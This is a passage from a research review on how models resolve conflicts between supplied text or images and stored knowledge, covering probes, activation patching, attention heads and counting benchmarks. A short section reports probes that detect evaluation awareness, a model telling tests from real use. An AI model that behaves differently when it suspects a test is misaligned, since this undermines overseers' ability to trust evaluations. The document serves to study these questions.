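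The stress test of lie detectors shows that neither the choice of model nor the use of its own answers is enough to cause a reversal. The test included Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the conversation study, and scored the model's own answers. The new probe's training also resembled the opposite-day control, since both labelled answers by their truth when the prompt demanded falsehoods. Under a short persona prompt, the probe still ranked the ordinary assistant's answers above the persona's, with an AUROC of at least 0.90.

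The remaining explanation is the conversation itself. A persona prompt describes a character for the model to play, but the chakra script contains many replies in which the model appears to have already made the false claims. Those replies may change how the model represents the topic more than a character description does. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because 32 biographical questions and answers did not produce a reversal in the persona study. Those exchanges described a person's life without arguing for the person's false beliefs.

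The probes may also have picked out different directions. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), *The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*, by Ying and colleagues, proposes that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject. If so, a probe trained on plain statements could follow a stable general direction, while one trained on answers to questions could follow another that changes with the conversation. Applying both probes at the same points in the chakra conversation would show whether the difference in results comes from the probe or the conversation.

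### Signs that an input is false, fictional or staged

Researchers can look for signs of doubt about the input itself instead of scoring a statement. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They put invented facts in the system prompt, such as New York City being the capital of Canada and lying in the Himalayas, and read the model's middle layers with a tool called a Jacobian lens.

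The lens estimates which words the activations at a given layer make more likely. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix that approximates that layer's effect on the last one, then passes the result through the model's output stage to get a score for every word. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", along with Chinese equivalents, appeared in the lens's output while the model processed an answer.

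In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. Because the original model would not normally write an answer based on such a fact, the researchers had it read answers written by another version of the model. Reading those answers might itself have made the words appear more strongly, but the researchers found a similar difference when the model read only the prompt.

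The other version was trained on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them invented. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact. When the prompt then contained a new false fact, words for falsity appeared no more strongly than with a true one. The model was also more likely to act on such facts without citing the prompt as their source. But it backed down when challenged more often than models fine-tuned on a single false fact, so the absence of these words does not show that a belief is firm.

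The researchers then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt as the source of a fact, and they warn that this training makes their behavioural results harder to trust. The lens reading was not part of the reward, which makes it a better check, although training could still have affected it indirectly.

A reading that counts only the word "false" would not show whether a model regards a document as a forgery, a novel or a test. Also counting words such as "fictional", "fake" and "simulated" would come closer to detecting reframing. Those words may appear for ordinary reasons, for example because the document is a news article about fake goods, so the reading would need a comparison with actual fiction.

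Activations also differ between real and invented names. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared the readings for real and made-up inventors. The reading for Nikola Tesla included "alternating", as in alternating current, while the one for the invented Helena Brandström contained only fragments of her name. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to read a similar distinction, including a probe, a single neuron and the size of the vector with which a name enters the model.

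A name that became known only after training would probably look invented by these measures. When Gemini 3 questioned whether GPT-5 was real, for example, it may have had no stored facts about the name. Unfamiliarity could help explain why a model reframes a document, but it is not evidence that the model has done so.

The closest work on detecting whether a model suspects an input is staged concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple probe could separate the two kinds of prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. At an AUROC of 0.7, a probe ranks a test prompt below a real one in 30% of pairs, which makes it too unreliable for judging a single conversation. Test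 prompts also tend to be tidier than real ones, so a probe might detect their style instead of anything like suspicion.

Counterfactual pairs would remove most of that problem. A researcher could show the model the same search results twice, once dated 2024 and once dated 2026, and compare the readings for "test" and "fictional" at the same words. If the readings rose only in the 2026 version, the model would probably be reframing the results, even if its written reasoning never questioned them. To find out whether the reframing is why the model keeps its old answer, the researcher would have to use activation patching to alter those activations and see whether the answer changes.

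## How stored knowledge and supplied text compete inside the network

A truth probe can show how a model rates a statement, but not how that rating affects the answer. To find out which parts of a network cause an answer, researchers alter its activations and check whether the answer changes. In most of this work, the model is given a passage that contradicts its stored knowledge, and it answers either from the passage or from memory. Researchers studied these answers for several years before they looked inside the network, and their early results seemed to conflict.

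### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by swapping names. In a passage about the First World War, they changed the country on which the United States declared war from Germany to Taiwan. Asked whom the US fought, a model that had learned the original answer could still reply "Germany". They measured this tendency with the memorisation ratio:

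M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is how often the model gives the old answer after the swap, and p(substitute) is how often it gives the new one. If a model answers "Germany" 20% of the time, "Taiwan" 60% and something else 20%, M is 0.25.

Models trained on one set of general questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for models trained on questions about news articles. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, M rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

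The models favored memory at least partly because they had learned in training to treat passages as unreliable. Some of the retrieved passages they trained on did not contain the answer, so answering from memory often worked. The less relevant the training passages were, the more the models relied on memory afterwards. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, M fell from nearly 30% to below 3% on familiar questions, and accuracy on unfamiliar questions improved by 4 to 7 points.

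Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first repeated the name swaps, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., and the larger open models resisted more than the smaller ones. The researchers then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the wrong answer. One fluently explained that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France. The models usually followed these passages.

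The models resisted contradictory text more when other passages supported the stored answer. The table shows how often two models kept the stored answer on questions about people, places and works, excluding replies of "uncertain".

| Passages for the stored answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
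| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it is reasonable. Two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a model that was confident beforehand should keep its answer. It is harder to defend models keeping their stored answers more often with two passages on each side than with one, because balanced evidence should cancel out regardless of the amount. The order of the passages should not matter either, but Llama2-7B kept its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting one did. The order hardly affected GPT-4.

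Models can also stop giving a stored answer when nothing contradicts it. After one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its stored answer 9.8% of the time and usually replied that it was uncertain. Llama2-7B gave an answer unrelated to the question 92.4% of the time. Researchers therefore need a control with an irrelevant passage before they treat the disappearance of a stored answer as an update.

### Evidence, commitment and task

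Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies disagree because they measured three different situations. In the first, the model is given only a contradicting document, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the document competes with the model's own answer, and the result depends on how well the model has learned the fact. In the third, the task determines which source the model should use.

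The experiment used 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each paired with one sentence naming a wrong answer. The table shows how often five models adopted the wrong answer. The last two columns come from a set of 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
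| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

Once a model had committed itself to an answer, it was more likely to keep it when the fact was famous than when it was obscure. Claude adopted the wrong answer for 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 became more resistant only when the commitment was a real earlier turn in the conversation. When the prompt just stated that the model had previously given a certain answer, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong one 98.2% of the time, about as often as with the sentence alone. The same statement made the two open models, DeepSeek and Llama, more resistant, and they adopted the wrong answer 80.2% and 70.0% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues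 also found that Gemma, another open model, resisted changing an answer that the prompt presented as its own.

The comparison is imperfect because the prompt that followed the model's own answer also included a statement that a new source disagreed. The models also answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without any document, so many of the "stored" answers were errors or guesses. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the evidence, so support for that part of the account comes from Xie's comparison of swapped names with fluent passages and from a second study. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models and found that replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage made all 31 more likely to give the answer in the text, by a median of 19 percentage points.

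The number of documents also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) says memorised answers are relatively rare in systems that read many retrieved passages. According to Jeripity Venkata, the rate was below 3.6% with 50 to 100 passages. The original researchers cautioned that this low rate would not hold for models with much richer stored knowledge, such as today's models.

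Sun and colleagues built several tasks around the same facts to separate the effect of the task from that of the evidence. Contradictions did little harm when a model only had to copy a sentence. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

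That is far worse than GPT-5.5's performance under a similar instruction in the table, but both the models and the tests differ. Jeripity Venkata supplied one sentence and warned that the document might contain errors, while Sun's group supplied whole passages about questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that "fails" such a test may have been persuaded by a good passage. A model that keeps its stored answer when told to use its own knowledge is following instructions, so a detector should not count that as an immunised response.

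Even the wording of the question can determine whether a model answers from stored knowledge or from the supplied text. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital, followed by a question in the form "What is the capital of Poland?" The model never gave the true capital. When they replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and let the model continue, it gave the true capital 95% of the time. Results from a single phrasing are therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model has stored a fact.

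### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the network cause an answer. This requires a measure of how strongly the model favors one answer over another. One such measure is the difference between two tokens' logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before it computes probabilities. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If "Warsaw" scores 4 points higher than "London", it is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

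Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads help a model answer that Warsaw is the capital of Poland when the prompt gives the capital as London.

1. **Clean run:** the researcher gives the model a prompt that states the capital correctly, records that Warsaw leads London by 4, and saves all the activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** the researcher changes "Warsaw" to "London" in the prompt. Warsaw's lead is now −2, so London is about seven times as likely.
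3. **Patched run:** the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces the output of one head, at the last token, with its saved output from the clean run. The later layers then compute their results from the altered activations.
4. **Comparison:** the researcher measures Warsaw's lead again and calculates how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch has closed.

The formula for the last step is:

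effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean result, and 0 means it did nothing. The table gives invented results for three heads.

| Head | Warsaw's lead after the patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | (1.0 + 2)/6 = 0.50 |
| B | −1.7 | (−1.7 + 2)/6 = 0.05 |
| C | −3.2 | (−3.2 + 2)/6 = −0.20 |

Head A closes only half the gap, but that is enough to change the answer from London to Warsaw, which is now nearly three times as likely. Head B has little effect, and the clean output of head C pushes the model further towards London.

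Patching shows whether a component's activation is enough to restore an answer, but not whether the model needs that component, because another head may carry the same information. Researchers test whether the component is needed by ablating it, usually by setting its output to zero. The combined effect of several heads may differ from the sum of their separate effects, since later layers can amplify or cancel a change.

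Patching results also depend on how the two prompts differ. The method finds the parts of the network that respond to that difference, whether it is one word or the instructions.

The logit lens, which needs less computation, applies the model's final output stage to activations from an earlier point to show which words already score highest there. Applied to a single head, it shows which words' scores that head directly raises or lowers. It doesn't change the activations, so it cannot establish a cause. It is least reliable in early layers.

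### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used the Poland and London example in one of the first studies of this kind, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They paired every country with every other country's capital to make 62,992 false statements. The small open models they tested gave the true capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data, and larger models gave it more often overall.

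The researchers then measured whether each of the 384 attention heads in the language model Pythia-1.4B directly raised the score of the true capital or that of the city in the prompt. Some heads, called memory heads here, consistently raised the score of the true capital, while others consistently raised that of the city in the prompt. When the researchers multiplied the output of the strongest memory head by −0.7, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the true capital only 4%.

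Scaling a single head was therefore enough to determine most answers. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's support for the true capital rather than just removing it, so the 88% does not measure how much the head normally contributes. Yu and colleagues also found that the head promotes geographical information in particular, so "memory head" is a rather broad name for it. Getting the model to favour memory was harder, and the effect did not always extend to other kinds of fact.

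*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined how a model's stored facts compete with false statements in the prompt. It used 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million weights, completed correctly on its own. Each fact was then preceded by a false version, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 96% of cases.

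In the early layers, the logit lens showed the stored answer, Apple, mainly at the word "iPhone", and the false answer at the word "Google". Attention heads then carried most of the information to the last token, where Google's lead began to grow after the fifth of 12 layers.

Ortu and colleagues found that the most active attention heads all attended to the word "Google", whichever answer they supported. The heads that favoured the stored answer, "Apple", mostly lowered Google's score and did little to raise Apple's directly. Multiplying a few of these attention values made the stored answer much stronger.

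This evidence suggests that the heads in GPT-2 that favor the stored answer attend to the contradictory word in the prompt and lower its score, so the network is not overlooking it. This resembles discounting, but the heads may lower the score of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, true or false. A researcher could test this by supplying the true sentence, that Apple developed the iPhone, and checking whether the same heads lower Apple's score.

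### Heads that change roles

A later study by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024) also described memory heads and context heads, and proposed switching off the problematic ones. Jeripity Venkata notes that these labels describe a head's main function, not its only one. Several results are evidence against a stable division between the two types. If the division were stable, a developer could monitor a few heads to learn whether the model was relying more on stored knowledge or supplied text.

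*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but the attention heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Gaotang Li and colleagues found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) that attention heads can switch between favouring memory and favouring context when the conflict changes only slightly, and that the effects of altering several heads do not simply add up. Altering a head chosen on one set of prompts may therefore have the opposite of the intended effect on another.

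Their own method, JUICE, tries to avoid this by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of the heads that contribute most to the desired answer, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in (described in *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026).

Fouilhé's results make the role changes less surprising. In Pythia-2.8B, putting a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered that share by 28 points in one Qwen model and 39 points in a Ministral model. If irrelevant text can reverse whether a model answers from the prompt, the heads responsible are unlikely to have fixed roles.

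In every model family tested, the logit lens showed a clear preference for one answer only in the second half of the network.

Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern when the contradiction lay within stored knowledge. They trained models on invented biographies, some of which gave two universities for the same person. They found no heads that settled such conflicts in general. Heads devoted to one of the competing facts were far more common for invented people than for real subjects. In GPT-2 XL, patching one late layer changed 21% of answers about invented people but only 9% of answers about real subjects. Much of the evidence for clear internal divisions comes from artificial facts and may not apply to messier ones.

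### Detecting a conflict and steering the choice

Researchers can also look for the conflict itself instead of the heads that resolve it. A conflict probe works like a truth probe, but it is trained on prompts in which a passage either agrees with or contradicts the model's stored answer. Yu Zhao and colleagues, in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2025), found that a probe can detect such conflicts in a model's middle layers, before the late layers determine the answer.

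A conflict probe would help identify when a model ignores a contradiction. If the model keeps its old answer and the probe finds no conflict, the model may never have registered the contradiction. If the probe finds a conflict, the model has at least processed the two answers as incompatible. However, passages that contradict common knowledge also contain unusual pairs of words, such as Poland and London, and a probe could learn to detect those instead. A control sentence about a flight from Poland to London contains the same pair without any contradiction, so a probe that detects conflict should not flag it.

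To change the outcome, Zhao's group used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a very large collection. For an activation vector h, it computes:

f = max(0, W·h + b), and then ĥ = D·f + c

The list f contains the strength of each feature, with negative values set to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space, and ĥ is the reconstructed vector. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make both the difference between h and ĥ and the sum of the feature strengths small. Keeping the sum small holds most strengths at zero, so each vector uses few features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a style.

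Zhao's group compared feature strengths when a model answered from memory and when it answered from the context. They then strengthened the features typical of one source and weakened those typical of the other while the model was answering. This moved answers towards either source without further training.

Steering of this kind shows that the features can influence the choice, but not that they normally do, because a strong enough push along many directions will change an answer. A feature that favours memory could also represent something as simple as the style of a quiz answer, rather than a judgement about the passage.

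### When an image contradicts memory

Vision-language models turn an image into vectors and process them alongside the text, so the same methods apply. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models odd images, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence like "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, both models preferred "moon". With the image, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the commonsense word in 27% of cases and Gemma 3 in 24%.

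The researchers picked the 20 heads that most favoured the image and the 20 that most favoured memory, nearly all in the last layers. At the final token, the image heads put about 61% of their attention on the image, and the memory heads put 29% there. Weakening the image heads' attention to the image and strengthening the memory heads' attention to the text raised the share of commonsense answers to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma 3. The reverse change lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. Altering 100 random heads had little effect.

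The image heads matter when the picture contradicts the models' stored knowledge, but the models don't need them for routine vision. The researchers tested this by suppressing the heads' attention to the picture during an ordinary test of whether objects are present in an image. Accuracy stayed the same, while removing the image altogether reduced it to chance.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching and ablation to five models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They showed each model a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour it was in the picture or what colour such objects usually are. All the models did well on the first question. On the second, the picture often misled them, with accuracy between 17.7 and 55.7%, compared with over 90% when objects had their usual colours.

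For the causal tests, the researchers kept only the images for which a model had answered both questions correctly, then swapped activations between the two questions while keeping the image the same. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of the heads had a marked effect, most of them in the second half of the network. Ablating the heads that promoted the requested answer made the models switch from red to blue in 68 to 96% of cases when the question was about the usual colour, but changed the answer in at most 7.5% of cases when it was about the picture.

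Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory instead. Some of these heads, mostly earlier ones, redirect the flow of information, and a few late ones write the answer. The researchers found most of the same heads with images that were odd in ways other than colour, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, although they had only 17 to 33 usable images per model.

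Comparing the two questions may exaggerate the asymmetry. Because only the question changed, the method would pick out heads that respond to the word "usually", even if they don't help weigh a picture against memory. When the researchers changed the image and kept the question fixed, ablating the heads they found altered up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues suggest varying both the question and the image in one experiment to find heads that respond specifically to the conflict between the two.

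The broad finding from text models also holds for models that take images: a small number of mostly late attention heads can change which source the answer follows. The details differ. Ortu's study found some heads that favor stored knowledge and others that favor the image, while Lietzow's found that answers from the image persist without any particular group of heads. However, Ortu and colleagues altered both groups at once, so their result does not show how much the image heads contribute alone.

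These experiments also show why activity in memory heads is not a sign of error. The model needed the heads that Lietzow's group removed to correctly answer "red" when asked about strawberries in general.

### How memory won

Suppose the travel assistant reads the notice about Ciudad de la Paz and still names Malabo as the capital. Patching might show that a few late heads are responsible, and that replacing their output changes the answer. There are several possible reasons for the original answer. Attention heads might never have carried the new name forward from the notice, or they might have given it little weight because the notice came from a weak source. Or earlier layers might have represented the notice as a page from a novel. All three would look much the same at the last token, where Malabo would score higher than Ciudad de la Paz.

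Studies of conflict have mostly examined that last token, which is a sensible place to look for the outcome but a poor place to find out how the model reached it. Reframing would probably begin earlier, at the words of the notice and of any description of its source. The prompts in these experiments also give a model little to reframe, because a bare sentence about Poland and London has no author, date or letterhead to suggest whether its source is reliable.

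Longpre and colleagues compared models' confidence when given original passages and when given the same passages with names swapped. In 62 to 76% of the cases where a model kept its original answer, it was more confident with the original passage than with the edited one. That figure should have been close to 50% if the passage had no effect. The drop in confidence therefore shows that the passage had some influence, but it doesn't show that the model detected a contradiction, because the edit also removed the original passage's support for the right answer.

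A better experiment would use the same notice twice, described once as coming from a government website and once as coming from a novel. The researcher would save the activations at the words of the notice in the government version and copy them into the novel version, without changing the late heads. If the assistant then named Ciudad de la Paz, its representation of the notice would have caused it to keep Malabo in the original novel version. If it still named Malabo, the cause could be the description of the source, which later layers can still use, or the new name might not have been reaching the answer at all. Patching the description as well would help separate these explanations.

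Discounting and reframing would still be hard to tell apart, because both depend on how the model represents the source. Varying the source's stated reliability in small steps might help. A model that discounts the notice should become steadily more likely to accept it as the stated reliability rises. If the model instead treats the notice as fiction, its answers should hardly change until something leads it to treat the notice as real.

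## Images that contradict what the model knows

A model may have good reason to doubt a written notice, because people forge notices. A question about what a picture shows leaves less room for doubt, because anyone can check the answer by looking, and researchers can confirm that the picture is clear by giving people the same task. Psychologists ran tests of this kind on people decades before there were models to test.

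### Trick playing cards

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students, starting at 10 milliseconds and increasing to one second. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. On average, students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114 milliseconds. At one second, they still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards.

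All but one of the students reported a normal card at least once when shown a trick one. For example, they called the red six of spades the six of hearts, or simply the six of spades. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students also gave compromise answers to red trick cards, such as a purple six of hearts or "the six of clubs illuminated by red light".

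A student who reported the six of hearts may have taken in the colour but not the shape, filled in the shape from experience, and so never noticed the contradiction. The student who mentioned red light had evidently taken in both the colour and the suit, and reconciled them by assuming the light was red. Six students noticed that the suit symbols were upside down for the suit they thought they saw. One of them, looking at black hearts, said, "The spades are turned the wrong way, I think." The orientation was good evidence that the symbols were not spades, but the student at first treated it as an oddity of the card.

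Students did better once they expected something odd. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, but only 84 if they had already seen two or three other trick cards. Practice with normal cards did not help. It is less certain that people resist odd input. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. It quotes their conclusion that the findings do not fit "an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

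### A rabbit with four ears

A vision-language model keeps the whole picture in its context while it answers. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such models on 554 pairs of images. For each pair, an image generator drew an ordinary subject and then changed the number of one of its parts, producing a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The rest of the image stayed unchanged, for the same reason that Zhang and Li changed only the decisive gene in their data files. People checked every pair by hand.

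The models then answered questions such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" by choosing from four numbers, including the true count and the usual one. The researchers switched off written reasoning where they could.

| | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

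The figures for people are majority votes among 25 participants who passed a screening test, so a typical person would probably do slightly worse. Even so, the altered images are easy for people to read. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal images, but on altered ones it did worse than two much smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

### Why poor counting does not explain the errors

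On altered images, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. Guessing among the three wrong options would have produced a match about a third of the time. The models still gave the usual count 39.3% of the time when they had to supply a number themselves, so offering it as an option did not cause the pattern either.

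The models gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of images with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36% of images with parts added. Careless counting could explain the errors on images with added parts, since a model that overlooks a dog's fifth leg will answer four. But overlooking parts should make a count too low, and the usual count is too high when parts have been removed.

Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more, so some of the errors at high counts are probably real miscounts. Accuracy on normal images did not fall this way, although seven ordinary parts should be as hard to count as seven unusual ones. The models were probably recalling many of the answers for normal images too, so their 91.6% accuracy on those images overstates how well they count what is in the pictures.

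An earlier benchmark, from *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), showed the same pattern in a more extreme form. It tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five correctly answered every question about familiar images, such as how many stripes the Adidas logo has. On altered versions, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of the time they gave the answer that would have been right for the original image. Accuracy was 2% on pictures of birds and mammals with an added leg. GPT-5, tested later, averaged 31% across the whole benchmark. The higher scores on CounterCount do not measure progress since then, because the older benchmark includes harder material, such as Go boards with 19 lines each way and small badges on cars.

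People make the same mistake when they have too little time. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people some of the animal pictures for 0.2 to 2 seconds. With 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, the figures were 94% and 5%.

The expectation can also come from the image itself. In another of the tasks, one cell of an invented grid broke the pattern of the cells around it, and models had to count the marks in that cell. They were right only 22% of the time, and 56% of their errors matched the surrounding pattern. So an answer that fits an expectation is evidence of stored knowledge only when nothing else in the image suggests that answer.

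### Five ways to make the models look

Alzahrani's group tried five changes to find out what triggers the usual answer. The table shows their effects, in percentage points, on the multiple-choice questions about altered images.

| Change | Models tested | Correct answers | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word | 16 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
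| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Allow written reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Calling a parrot "this animal" made no difference, so the word "parrot" did not prompt the usual answer. The models could recognise the bird from the picture. But when Vo's group printed the subject's name above each image, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

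Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise but leaves the parts countable, so the improvement suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. The improvement may be small because the models can still recognise the subject from its parts, for example a bird from a feather. In the earlier benchmark, removing the background raised accuracy much more, from 17% to 38%, but it also gave the models a simpler picture to search.

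The warning told models that counts might be unrealistic and added, "Count only what you actually see." A model that had noticed the extra ears but dismissed them as a flaw in the image could now count them. Average accuracy still rose only to 53.8%, so such reinterpretation probably does not explain most of the errors, unless the models also disregarded the instruction. People scored about the same with and without the warning.

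Written reasoning helped about as little, though the researchers ran each of the four models only once in this mode. In the 2025 benchmark, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Models may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall does not show that long reasoning reduces accuracy.

### Evidence that is encoded but not used

When an image shows extra ears, a model may give the wrong count because its activations never encoded them, or because they did but the model did not use that information in its answer. Better vision would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

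Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the evidence is often present but underused. They base this on attention from the last token to the image vectors covering the counted parts, which they measured in two models. It was 35% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20% higher in Gemma-3-4B. However, they did not train a probe to read the count. The correct and wrong answers also came from different images, and the parts may have been easier to see in the images the models got right.

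The researchers therefore also changed the attention directly. In the heads that already attended most to the counted parts, they multiplied the weight on those parts by a factor α of 2 or 3, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. If a head originally gave the parts a share s of its attention, the new share is:

new share = αs / (αs + 1 − s)

With α = 3, a share of 10% becomes 0.3/1.2, or 25%, but the model receives no new information. So if the answer changes from two ears to four, the image vectors must already have contained something that favoured four.

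The researchers tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best, so the average gain of 3.3 points is the most this method achieved. For Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate open model, the gain was 0.9 points, or five images out of 554. In half of the models, the best setting also stopped the selected heads from attending to the rest of the image, so part of the gain may have come from hiding the familiar subject, as blurring does. The experiment supports the idea of unused evidence for a small share of the errors and leaves most unexplained.

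Vo's group found more direct evidence by training probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model made up of an image encoder, a step that converts the encoder's output for the language model, and the language model itself. They trained a probe at each stage to tell four legs from five, using several thousand generated pictures of mammals. They did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where the model should have no expectation about the number.

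| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could still detect the difference at its last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence. "Overrides" may be too strong, since most of the information survived to the last layer but the answer did not reflect it. The representation may be what Lepori and colleagues call inert.

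The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, so it may have picked up a faint signal that the model had never learned to use. It may also have detected traces of editing rather than legs, because the researchers usually made a five-legged animal by editing a picture of a normal one. Testing the same probe on pictures of four-legged animals with a similar edit, such as a changed tail, could rule this out. The model was also poor at counting rectangles, so stored knowledge cannot be its only problem.

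Models trained to point at each object as they count can extract the right number from these pictures. Moondream-2B, one such model with only two billion weights, gave the right count for 74% of the animals with an extra leg. This does not establish that the five leading models had encoded the extra leg. To find out, researchers would need to read the count inside those models and then alter it, as the patching studies did with the colours of recoloured objects.

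### Missing parts, logos and brain scans

Pictures can also contradict stored knowledge in ways that don't involve counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which covers five kinds of image. The table gives averages for eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Kind of image | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images | Expected answer on altered images |
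|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with an expected part missing | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Unusual counts | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
| Changed fashion logos and patterns | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
| Common objects with an unusual feature | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Altered brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

PriVE-Bench's prompts reminded the models of what is usually true before asking what the picture showed. This makes it a harsher test than CounterCount, whose questions are neutral, so models would probably make these errors less often in ordinary use.

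For the brain scans, the researchers used two types of MRI image of the same slice of a patient's brain. The images line up exactly but show tissue with different contrast. The researchers cut the tumour out of one and pasted it into the other, so its contrast no longer matched the tissue around it. The models had to judge whether the tumour region and its surroundings came from the same type of scan.

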